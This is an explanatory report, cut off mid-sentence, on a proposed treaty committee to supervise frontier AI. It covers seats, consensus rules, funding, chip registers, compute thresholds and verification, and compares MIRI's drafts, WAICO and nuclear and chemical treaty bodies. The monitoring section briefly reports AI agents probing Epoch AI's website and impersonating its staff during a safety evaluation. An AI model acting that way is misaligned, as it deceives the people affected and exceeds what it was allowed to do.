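# An International Committee to Supervise AI Development: Membership, Investigative Powers, Consensus and Funding

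## The proposed committee and where the idea comes from

An international committee to supervise AI development would be a treaty body, a standing institution that states create by agreement. Each party to the treaty would have one representative on the committee. A party is a state, or a body such as the European Union, that has accepted the treaty as binding. The committee would monitor how the parties develop AI and could investigate any party it suspected of breaching the treaty. It would decide by consensus, and the parties would share its costs equitably.

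As of December 2026, no such committee exists, and no international body can inspect AI development. The European Union regulates large models on its own market through its AI Act, but it acts as lawmaker for its member states and has no right to enter a data centre in China or the United States. No published treaty draft appears to contain exactly this committee. The design uses provisions that are common in treaties, but drafters of AI treaties have so far combined them in other ways.

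The committee would supervise frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Billions of people already use AI of some kind, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that an international body should concentrate on the advanced systems that pose global risks, while admitting that the line is hard to draw and keeps moving. Most proposals draw it using training compute, a proxy for capability that counts the arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. More compute has tended to bring more capability, and a developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas nobody can reliably predict capability that early.

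### How a treaty creates a body

Governments negotiate and sign a treaty, then ratify it, each confirming through its own domestic procedure that the treaty binds it. The treaty enters into force once enough of them have ratified it. If the parties want an institution to oversee the treaty, they normally set out in the text its organs, the powers of each organ, how it makes decisions and where its money comes from. The institution has little authority beyond what the parties wrote down.

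Some treaties instead rely on an existing institution. Inspections under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, are carried out by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which states founded in 1957. AI has no such agency. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability, therefore says in the notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that an AI treaty must also commit its parties to creating one.

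A third route is the framework convention, a broad treaty whose parties settle the details later in separate agreements called protocols. The UN climate convention works this way. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, applies the model to AI with nine possible protocols. The risk is that the parties never agree to set up the supervisory body. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas favour a framework convention for AI but advise the parties to specify verification and set up an institution at the start.

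Large treaty bodies usually have three kinds of organ. The plenary, in which every party has a seat, sets policy and adopts the budget, and often meets only once a year. The council consists of some of the parties, acting for the rest, and is small enough to meet at short notice. The secretariat is the permanent staff, including inspectors and technical experts. The proposed committee is a plenary, with one representative per party, but it also has the tasks that other treaties give to a council and a secretariat. Diplomats would not do work such as counting chips in data centres themselves, so in practice the committee would need its own staff or staff borrowed from the parties.

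Three decision rules matter for what follows:

- Under consensus, a decision passes if no party formally objects.
- Under unanimity, a decision passes only if every party votes for it.
- Under majority voting, a decision passes with more than half of the votes, or with a larger stated share, such as two thirds, where the treaty requires a qualified majority.

Consensus and unanimity both let one party block a decision, but only unanimity requires every party to express agreement. A government that dislikes a decision but does not want to be seen stopping it can let it pass under consensus by staying silent. Under unanimity, its silence would block the decision.

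### Why states might want supervision

One reason for international supervision is that harm from AI crosses borders. People can use a model from almost anywhere, and a cyberattack or a pathogen designed with its help can spread beyond the country where the model was trained. Ho and colleagues concluded that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the state that adopts it, because that state remains exposed to whatever other states permit.

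The other reason is mutual fear. Suppose two governments both believe that slower development would be safer. Both gain if both hold back, but a government that holds back alone gives up economic and military advantages and is still exposed to the risks the other creates. When neither can see what the other is doing, holding back looks like the worst choice, so both press on even though neither wants to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. A promise alone would not help much, since each side would assume that the other was hiding chips. Supervision is meant to show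 each government what the other is doing, so that it can hold back without taking its rival's word.

The argument rests on two disputed premises, one of which is that the risks justify restraint. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be enough to justify it, and they note that many experts put the chance at around that level. Two years earlier, Ho and colleagues stressed how much experts disagreed about the dangers.

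It also assumes that outsiders can check, which AI's reliance on physical hardware makes easier. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observed that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list, while many steps of the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies. Frontier training also needs very large data centres, which are hard to hide. Belfield conceded that the case would weaken if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made such data centres unnecessary. On algorithms, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, so a committee would have to detect smaller and smaller training runs.

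A national regulator deals with companies directly. It can demand their documents, refuse a licence, impose a fine and go to court if they resist. A treaty body deals with governments, and usually depends on them to give it access to a company and to stop that company. Scholefield and colleagues accept this in their own proposal, which gives states the final responsibility for pausing a dangerous project. Oddly, a government under suspicion would also sit on the committee. But a treaty body offers a lawful way to see what is happening in other countries, which no national regulator has.

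States can also sign an AI treaty that leaves each country to supervise its own compliance. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Scholefield and colleagues call the first legally binding international treaty on the subject, takes roughly this approach. Each party must establish its own independent mechanism to oversee compliance, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). This may protect a country's own citizens well enough, but it does little for a government worried about a secret training run abroad.

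### From an "IAEA for AI" to full treaty texts

The idea of an international inspector for AI entered public debate in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In May the leaders of OpenAI, the company that makes it, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* (2023) quoted the proposed powers, which included inspecting systems, requiring audits and restricting how widely a company could deploy them. OpenAI's post proposed this oversight only for efforts above some threshold of capability or computing resources.

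In June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that he too would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA. He added that only member states, not the UN Secretariat, can create such an agency (MalaysiaNow, 2023). But *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a United Nations University working paper, recommended that any UN institution for AI build norms and consensus rather than take on technical regulation, because the UN had little capacity for technical oversight. This is a fair objection to giving the job to the UN as it stands, but a weaker one to a new treaty body, which could hire the specialists the UN lacks if its parties were willing to pay for them.

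Ho and colleagues, a group led from Google DeepMind with co-authors at OpenAI and several universities, sorted the possibilities in July 2023. They described four institutions:

- a commission to build scientific agreement about AI's benefits and risks;
- a governance organisation to set safety standards and help states apply them;
- a collaborative to spread access to advanced AI;
- a joint project for safety research.

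Under the paper's proposals, only the governance organisation would monitor compliance, and only "possibly". The least intrusive option is for states to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A more intrusive one is for an outside body to review whether each state has adopted and enforced the right rules, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. The most intrusive is to inspect large data centres. The paper warns that states are harder to persuade to join more intrusive regimes. It also suggests that urgent risks might call for a small group of leading states at first, with broader membership where lasting agreement matters more.

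Advocates of a treaty wanted a firmer commitment. An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, called for worldwide limits on training compute and an international commission to monitor whether states complied. In late 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) provided a complete treaty text. Under it, states would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those trained with between 10^21 and 10^24. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, some twenty times the cap.

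Miotti's draft is strict about compute but cautious about supervision. The parties would report the size and location of their own large concentrations of chips, meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the thresholds and the working of the treaty, and take suspected cases of highly dangerous development to the UN Security Council. But the agency meant to verify all this would not exist when the treaty took effect. The parties would only undertake to negotiate in good faith to create it, and separately to negotiate a protocol for investigations by independent evaluators inside their borders. A government could therefore sign the treaty, join the talks and still oppose every proposed version of the agency.

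In September 2024, Belfield proposed an International AI Agency that would introduce inspections in stages. It would grow out of the network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries had set up to test advanced models. The agency would supervise national regulators more than laboratories. It would first harmonise national rules, then monitor whether countries followed them, and only at the end try out audits and inspections of data centres. Belfield paired the agency with a trade rule barring countries without a certified system of regulation from importing the most advanced chips.

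By March 2025 there were enough proposals for Scholefield and colleagues to review them. Most relied on compute thresholds, which ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The review proposes a "conditional" treaty under which safety institutes would set a threshold and examine models above it during development. Developers could train these models as long as the institutes were convinced that the risks were acceptable. If they were not, the state concerned would have to ensure a pause. A network of national institutes would thus do most of the supervisory work. Scholefield and colleagues also see a case for having an international institution carry out the inspections, since inspectors who answer to no single government would arouse less suspicion between states.

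MIRI specified the body itself in more detail than any of these did. Members of both houses of the US Congress were among the people who had asked it for concrete proposals, as it explains in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and its technical governance team sketched a treaty in response. The September 2025 version creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a plenary, a 15-seat council and a technical secretariat. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the agency would receive the training code in advance, could refuse permission if it did not get enough access to the data, and could order a pause if the model began to show worrying abilities. It would also monitor every sizeable cluster of AI chips. The council would approve short-notice inspections by majority vote, and all parties would pay towards the regular budget on a scale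 derived from the UN's.

Two months later Scher and colleagues, part of the same MIRI team, published a version with much the same restrictions but a very different governing structure. Its council initially consists of only the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, and its members fund the regular budget and can each veto the technical body's actions. That body still tracks chips and reviews training, but any run above 10^22 FLOP also needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the council's rule as "unanimous consensus", which combines two terms that lawyers distinguish, though the difference matters little with only two members.

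The proposed committee gives every party a seat and a share of the cost, as in the September draft, and decides by consensus, as in the November draft. Neither MIRI draft combines these features. Scher and colleagues explain that they kept the council small because an agreement is most responsive and flexible when few parties have to consent to a change. Because every party on the proposed committee can object, it loses some of that flexibility with each state that joins.

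## Who sits on the committee

"One representative per party" means that each party has one seat, held by someone who speaks for its government. Treaties have used this formula for decades. The 1980 convention on the marine life of the Southern Ocean gives each member of its commission one representative, who may bring alternates and advisers. Chapter IV of the European Patent Convention uses nearly the same wording for the council that oversees the European Patent Office. Each state appoints one representative and one alternate, and advisers or experts may help them.

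Each seat belongs to a party rather than to the person who occupies it. Under the agreement that set up the OPEC Fund, a development lender owned by oil-exporting states, a member's finance minister can replace its representative just by notifying the Fund's president. Delegates follow instructions from their governments, and they usually ask for more time when no instructions have arrived. An alternate takes the seat when the representative is away. Advisers prepare positions and sometimes speak, but bringing more of them doesn't give a party more say in decisions.

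Each seat normally carries one vote, according to a briefing note on treaty voting rules by KEI (2024), an American research group. Some agreements require an accredited representative to be in the room to vote, and a few let a representative vote for only one state, so that a small state cannot give its vote to a more powerful ally. Where a body decides by consensus, a state that stays away loses its chance to object.

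Some other treaties leave many decisions to a council. The parties elect its members, or the treaty reserves seats for particular states. Others give every state a seat but weight the votes. Under the World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement*, every member state has a governor, but most votes come with shares in the bank's capital, so the United States casts around 16% of the total. A body can also consist of experts serving in a personal capacity, whom governments may nominate but not instruct.

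### The argument for equal seats

Equal seats are the default, but states depart from it whenever they see a good enough reason. The default comes from the legal equality of states. The UN Charter bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members, and a treaty that seated only some parties would seem to rank them. But legal equality mainly means that no state can bind another without its consent, and it does not settle how many votes each should have. The same Charter gives five states permanent seats and a veto on the Security Council, and the World Bank's members agreed to weighted voting without ceasing to be equals in law.

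A second premise is that those bound by a rule should have a say in it. This has more force for AI than for most treaties, because the obligations would have to change after signature. A government that accepted a cap of 10^24 FLOP on training has not accepted a cap of 10^22. The objection is that a training cap places almost no burden on Lesotho at present and a heavy one on American companies, yet each government would have the same say over it. Lesotho could answer that it is exposed to the dangers too. The disagreement is then about whether influence should depend on the burden of a rule or on exposure to the risk. Even exposure is an awkward basis for equal seats, since it would seem to give India, with over a billion people at risk, far more weight than Tuvalu, with about ten thousand.

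Some also argue that states comply more readily with decisions they helped to make. Officials who took part know what a decision requires, have probably defended it at home, and cannot easily call it a foreign imposition. But the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states tend to sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, so a good record of compliance may be weak evidence of what caused it. A seat is also useful to a government that intends to cheat, since its delegate may learn what inspectors suspect and when they plan to come. The argument seems plausible for routine duties such as filing reports, but it is much weaker for a government hiding a training run, which is what the committee exists to catch.

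### Equal seats and unequal computing power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in a sample of 500 large AI computing systems, and China about 15%. If all 193 members of the UN joined the treaty, these two countries would have about 90% of the measured capacity and 1% of the seats. A majority could then adopt rules that fell almost entirely on two governments, either of which could ignore them. Consensus would remove that danger, but it would let any of the other 191 parties hold up a measure on which the United States and China had agreed.

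The figures count machines by location, though their owners and users may be in other countries. A data centre in Malaysia might contain chips that an American company owns and a Chinese developer rents. Inspectors would need Malaysia's permission to enter, so Malaysia's delegate would matter even if no Malaysian company trained frontier models. Delegates from countries that make chipmaking equipment would matter too, and a ranking by computing power alone would undervalue their seats. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only manufacturer of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

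Committee members also need technical expertise to judge compliance. Suppose a developer reports a 30-day run on 1,000 H100s, widely used Nvidia AI chips that can each perform roughly 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, the run takes about 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP and breaks a cap of 10^24, but at 35% it takes about 9 × 10^23 and stays under. Whether the developer has broken the treaty therefore depends on a percentage that the developer itself supplies and a career diplomat has no way to check. Large parties would send engineers as advisers, but a small one might send a single official who also covers several other organisations and would probably follow whichever larger delegation seemed trustworthy.

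Delegates would also have to judge their own governments, and they cannot be expected to support an inspection that their government has ordered them to prevent. International law has a partial remedy in recusal. In 1925 the Permanent Court of International Justice advised on a border dispute between Turkey and Iraq, then under British mandate. It held that the League of Nations Council had to decide unanimously but should not count the votes of the parties to the dispute, because nobody can be judge in their own cause. An AI treaty could likewise exclude the vote of a party under investigation, though its allies could still vote.

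A small committee would also work faster. Twenty delegates could consider a proposed inspection in an afternoon, whereas if 193 each spoke for five minutes, the speeches alone would take 16 hours. Most of the 193 would stay silent, but all would need the papers, and many would need instructions from ministries in other time zones.

### How other bodies fill their seats

| Body | Who has a seat | Seats |
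|---|---|---|
| Antarctic marine commission (CCAMLR) | The original parties, plus later ones while they fish or do research in the area | 27 |
| IAEA Board of Governors | States that the outgoing Board designates for their nuclear technology (13 in recent years), plus 22 that the full membership elects | 35 |
| Executive Council of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate | States that the plenary elects by region, with some places for those with large chemical industries | 41 |
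| Conference of the Parties, Council of Europe AI convention | Every party | No fixed number |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Individual experts | 40 |
| Council of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Every member state | 38 if all founders ratify |
| MIRI draft, September 2025: council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, plus ten elected states | 15 |
| MIRI draft, November 2025: council | The United States and China, with room for others | 2 at first |

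The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) is the obvious model for the proposed committee, since each member has one representative and it takes substantive decisions by consensus. But a state that joined its convention later has a seat only while it fishes or does research in Antarctic waters, and ten parties have none. An AI treaty could use a similar test and seat only parties that host large computing clusters or make essential equipment. That would keep the committee small but exclude most of the countries that bear the risk. CCAMLR also has a scientific committee to which each member sends a qualified scientist. This brings in expertise, although governments still choose the experts.

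The IAEA's founding statute reserves seats on its Board of Governors for the states most advanced in atomic technology without naming them, so the membership can change as countries advance or fall behind. An AI committee would need such a rule even more, because the ranking of states could change within a few years. But someone has to decide which states qualify, and at the IAEA the outgoing Board does this, which gives sitting members an advantage.

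The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 parties, does not guarantee any state a permanent seat on its council. In 2023 Russia stood for re-election and lost, so it was off the council for the first time since the organisation began work in 1997. Elections thus allow the parties to remove a government they distrust. The United States and China seem very unlikely to join an AI treaty on those terms.

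Every party to the Council of Europe's AI convention will have a representative on its Conference of the Parties. The Conference is meant to review how the parties apply the convention, exchange information and help settle disputes. It will have no inspectors. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and seven other states signed the convention on 5 September 2024, according to the Council of the European Union. No signatory had ratified it by the summer of 2026, according to Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean.

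Once that convention is in force, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers may invite states that did not help negotiate it to join. Such controls on entry are common. The OECD (2024) proposed merging its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of mostly wealthy countries, and having existing members admit new ones by consensus. In a supervisory committee, a consensus rule would let one member shut out a rival whose data centres everyone else wanted to inspect.

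### Delegates or independent experts

The UN chose individuals for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created through resolution 79/325 (2025). The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They assess published evidence about AI and have no right to enter a laboratory. An earlier UN advisory group worked in a similar way, and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), records broad agreement among members, none of whom was expected to endorse every point. Government delegates find that kind of agreement harder to give, because others may later hold their states to the text.

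Independent experts can also check whether states keep their promises. The International Narcotics Control Board, 13 people who serve in a personal capacity, monitors how governments apply the UN drug treaties and publishes its criticisms. Such a board can report an awkward finding without asking a foreign ministry first. But it cannot commit a government to anything, and a government that dislikes the finding may dismiss it as the opinion of 13 individuals. A state might also put pressure on its own nationals on the board, particularly if they work for its universities or companies. For AI, it seems sensible to let experts establish what happened in a data centre and leave delegates, one per party, to decide what the parties should do about it.

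### WAICO: every member in the room

The World AI Cooperation Organization is probably the closest thing to the proposed committee that governments have agreed to create. China proposed it in 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, listed 37 members by early August in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Iran. The United States, Japan, South Korea, India and every EU member state have not joined, nor have most of the countries that make advanced chips or the machines for producing them.

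China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). There were 38 founding members by then, and China was the first to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force.

According to Magliveras's article-by-article analysis of the agreement, WAICO has two organs, a Council and a Secretariat that carries out the Council's decisions. Despite its name, the Council is a plenary body that makes decisions in sessions of all the members. It elects its chair with geographical balance in mind, approves new members and can set up subsidiary bodies. Any state may apply for membership. A member can leave after giving at least a year's notice, but still owes any unpaid amounts.

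The Council seeks consensus first. If every effort to reach it fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided that two thirds of all members attend. A minority of the membership could therefore bind the rest, though only when many members stay away. Magliveras calculates that 13 of the 29 original signatories could carry a decision, and that in an organisation of three members a single vote might be enough, but both figures assume abstentions. With 29 members the quorum is 20, and if all 20 vote, a decision needs 14 votes. With three members the quorum is two, and both must agree unless one abstains. If all 38 founders ratify, the quorum is 26 and 18 votes could be enough.

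Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's classes, possibly adjusted for economic development and ability to pay. With the Council's approval, WAICO may also take money from other governments, companies and individuals, as long as this does not distort its purposes, and it may earn revenue from joint projects. Such funding does little harm in an organisation that promotes cooperation, but a supervisory body that accepted gifts from AI companies would have an obvious conflict of interest.

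WAICO is not a supervisory body, however, because its functions do not include monitoring or inspection. They include matching supply with demand for AI among members, building capacity, aligning national rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. The agreement also covers only civilian AI, which would leave out a military training run. WAICO may still influence the rules that others apply. One contributor to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, a collection of comments from European researchers, calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far, but warns Europe against dismissing it.

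SESEC points out that most members have limited technological capabilities. Governments also differ in whom they send. When five more states signed on 31 July, Brunei and Togo sent ministers responsible for digital affairs, Iran and Sudan sent their ambassadors, and Vietnam sent a chargé d'affaires, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Such officials are adequate for signing a treaty, but a committee that had to assess training code would need different people.

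### MIRI's move from fifteen seats to two

MIRI changed its mind about membership within two months, between its two drafts. The September 2025 draft appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders. Under its *Article III*, every party has a seat and one vote in the plenary, which sets policy, adopts the budget and elects ten of the council's 15 members. These ten serve two-year terms, with five elected each year, and must represent a fair geographical spread. The other five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, who have no veto because the council can decide by majority. The council appoints a director-general for four years, renewable once, to run a technical secretariat with divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use, controlling research and similar work.

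The reserved seats are an odd fit for AI. They go to countries such as France, Russia and the United Kingdom, which have permanent places on the Security Council because of the outcome of the Second World War. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, on which the chip industry depends, would have to win an election to get a seat.

The same draft applies the one-representative rule at a lower level. *Article VIII* on the If Anyone Builds It site has each party provide a representative to the secretariat's research-controls division. The division sorts restricted AI research into work that is banned and work that may continue under supervision, answers researchers' questions about the boundary between the two, and can revise the categories through the procedure in Article III. This gives small states a say in technical decisions they could not otherwise influence.

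Having party representatives in the division also creates two problems. International secretariats normally forbid their staff to take instructions from governments, but Article VIII does not specify whether these representatives would be barred from doing so. More seriously, parties must make supervised research available to the division for review. If the division includes someone from every party, new methods for training AI could reach every government in the treaty, including those least trusted not to use them.

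By November the plenary no longer governed and the council had shrunk to two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues say decision-making power should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities". The two countries lead in AI, so no agreement can work without them, and together they could attract or pressure nearly every other country. The draft also supports each country's own monitoring of the other, so a neutral majority matters less. Other states could join the council later if they had significant power or particular leverage over AI development, as a major chip producer might.

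If the aim is a quick halt, this is the more realistic design, because two governments can settle a technical question in days. But it gives up the principle that parties should have a say in the rules that bind them. The agreement is supposed to become global, so two governments could end up tightening the limits on research and chips in over a hundred other countries. Scher and colleagues would offer those countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanction any that still refused to join. Some would sign, but it is doubtful that they would cooperate with inspectors as readily as states with a vote, and Scher and colleagues' faith in American and Chinese influence does not really resolve that doubt.

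### Taiwan and the European Union

Taiwan is the hardest case for a rule that gives seats to states. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so any system for tracking chips from the factory would have to begin there. But only about a dozen states recognise Taiwan diplomatically. The government in Beijing, which has represented China at the UN since 1971, regards the island as part of China and would oppose its joining as a state. If existing parties admitted new ones by consensus, China alone could keep Taiwan out.

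A treaty body can include Taiwan without recognising it as a state. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", a category open to territories that run their own trade policy. In the commission that manages tuna in the western Pacific, it sits as Chinese Taipei, a "fishing entity", under an annex that lets it accept the rules and take part in decisions without signing as a state. Beijing accepted both arrangements. An AI treaty could create a similar category for economies that make advanced chips, although Beijing might resist this in a body concerned with national security.

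The committee could also inspect Taiwan without giving it a seat. The IAEA has continued to apply safeguards there since it expelled Taipei's government in 1971, relying in part on an agreement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement would deal with the most urgent problem, counting the chips, but it would leave the Taiwanese with no say over rules that could shut down much of their largest industry.

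The European Union could be represented by the EU itself, by its member states, or by both. The EU can join treaties in its own right, but national security remains the responsibility of its member states, and its AI Act does not cover military AI. If only the EU had a seat, its representative could answer questions about a commercial model but probably not about a French defence ministry data centre. If only the member states had seats, their 27 delegates would lack the EU's regulatory powers. If both were represented, the EU and its members would hold 28 seats, compared with one for the United States.

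Treaties that admit both a regional organisation and its member states usually divide authority between them and cap their votes. Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the Global Green Growth Institute*, a regional organisation must declare which of the treaty's subjects its members have given it authority over, and must report any substantial change. KEI notes that some agreements let such an organisation vote on behalf of its members, an exception that mainly benefits the EU. CCAMLR gives the EU and eight of its member states separate seats, nine of the 27 in total, and requires them to make clear before a decision which of them will take part.

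Capping votes matters less under consensus, where the problem is how many parties can object. EU law obliges member states not to undermine a common EU position, so the EU and its 27 members would mostly act together on commercial AI. On military systems, each could object separately. An AI treaty would do best to admit both the EU and its members, but let either the EU or its members speak on any given subject, not both. It would also need a rule for data centres that serve both civilian and military customers, since European governments may well disagree about who is responsible for them.

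### A plenary, a council and a secretariat

The usual compromise is to keep the plenary but have a council handle suspected breaches and a secretariat do the technical work. The parties appoint the secretariat's director but cannot instruct the director in individual cases. The IAEA and the OPCW are both organized this way, and MIRI's September draft proposes the same structure.

For AI, the council would need guaranteed places for the few parties with the most computing power. The list of those parties could be updated every few years using chip records produced under the treaty. Members elected from each region would fill the remaining places. A party under investigation would lose its vote on the matter. The proposed committee would remain as the plenary, with one representative from each party. It would be the largest of the three organs but would give up most of its urgent work.

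The value of that plenary seat would depend on which decisions the treaty leaves to the plenary. In MIRI's September draft, the plenary can revise the annexes only on the council's recommendation. If delay would be dangerous, the director-general can change the compute thresholds immediately, and the change needs only the council's approval to last beyond thirty days. A state outside the council would therefore vote on the agency's budget but not on how much computing power its own companies could use.

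## What monitoring national AI development involves

Monitoring is the routine collection and checking of information about all the parties, whether or not anyone suspects them, while an investigation is an inquiry into one suspected breach. Monitoring might mean that every party reports its AI chips each quarter and the committee's staff compare the reports with factory records. If one party's figures were 40,000 chips short and its explanation made no sense, the committee would have grounds for an investigation. The distinction matters politically because a government can accept a routine that applies to everyone without admitting that it is under suspicion. Monitoring can still include visits, as it does at the IAEA, whose inspectors regularly go to nuclear plants that are not under suspicion.

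### What the committee could observe

Companies hold most of the information, so each party would need a domestic law requiring them to report it to a national authority, which would then pass it on in a national declaration. The committee could also get some of the information in other ways.

| Subject | Who holds the information | How the committee could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | Chipmakers, suppliers, distributors, customs authorities | Supply-chain and customs records |
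| Data centres and their power use | Owners, cloud providers, grid operators | National registers, satellite images, electricity records |
| Training runs | Developers, and cloud providers that rent chips to them | Declarations before a run starts |
| Model test results | Developers, national AI institutes | Institutes' reports, or the committee's own tests |
| Incidents | Developers, users, victims | National reports, whistleblowers |
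| Research | Researchers and their employers | Publications, interviews, whistleblowers |

Monitoring starts with locating chips, because most of the other checks depend on it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party has 120 days to submit a register of its sizeable clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips count as working until the draft's technical body certifies their destruction, so that a government can't, for example, report 10,000 working chips as broken and keep using them.

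The committee's staff could then check that the chips a party held at the start, plus those it has received, minus those it has destroyed or sent abroad, equal the chips in its register. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make chips. Outsiders can already produce rough counts. Epoch AI, in *Our latest work*, estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing capacity of 2 million H100s. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, that is nearly 100,000 chips. A register that relied on importers'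 own reports would probably miss most of them.

Large data centres are hard to hide, partly because they use so much power. An H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them use as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings and power lines, and grid operators know how much electricity the sites use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. But 16 H100s fit in a single rack and use only about as much power as 20 homes. The committee would have no satellites of its own. It could buy commercial images or accept pictures from the parties' intelligence services, though other parties might suspect those services of choosing the pictures selectively. Images and power readings indicate only how much computing a site could be doing,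 not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

The committee would depend on the developer for that. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the advance report on a run includes the code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. If the developer rents its chips, staff can also compare the report with the cloud provider's bill. Scher and Thiergart describe a fuller version called compute accounting, in which a data centre logs everything its chips do, outsiders check the log by rerunning some of the jobs, and the operator tries to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a similar log for companies that agree to slow down. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that further auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

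Tests measure what a model can do, which is closer to what the parties care about. A national AI institute can test any foreign model whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public. The US government's institute tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. Closed models are harder to test because a developer could submit a weaker version than the one it uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. They doubt that today's chips could withstand a determined government, and they consider the science of testing too immature to establish many of the properties that matter.

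Incident reports cover what has already gone wrong. The developer may know first, but the target may be the one to publish a report, as Epoch AI did in November 2026 after AI agents probed its website and impersonated its staff during an outside safety evaluation. The committee should therefore accept reports from victims as well as from governments. The number of reported incidents is a poor guide to compliance, though, because the country that reports the most may have the most honest companies.

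Research leaves the fewest physical traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American papers on fission had stopped appearing. AI companies already keep much of their best work secret, so silence from them reveals little. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing. But interviews would matter less if AI systems did most of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how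 it divides its computing power. Outsiders cannot calculate any of these without the company's own records.

Even a company that cooperates with an investigation may not let others see the evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A committee would face a worse version of this problem, because its delegates would represent the governments of those developers' countries. Its staff might have to ask China to accept a finding about an American company without seeing the reasons for it, or ask the United States to accept one about a Chinese company.

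### Thresholds and the 16-chip limit

Besides its two compute thresholds, 10^22 FLOP for reporting a training run and 10^24 for the ban, Scher and colleagues' draft has a limit on hardware. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, whether in one place or linked by a fast network, must be in a declared facility. The thresholds restrict the total computation in a run, and the cluster limit restricts how quickly anyone can compute without being watched. The time that a run takes is

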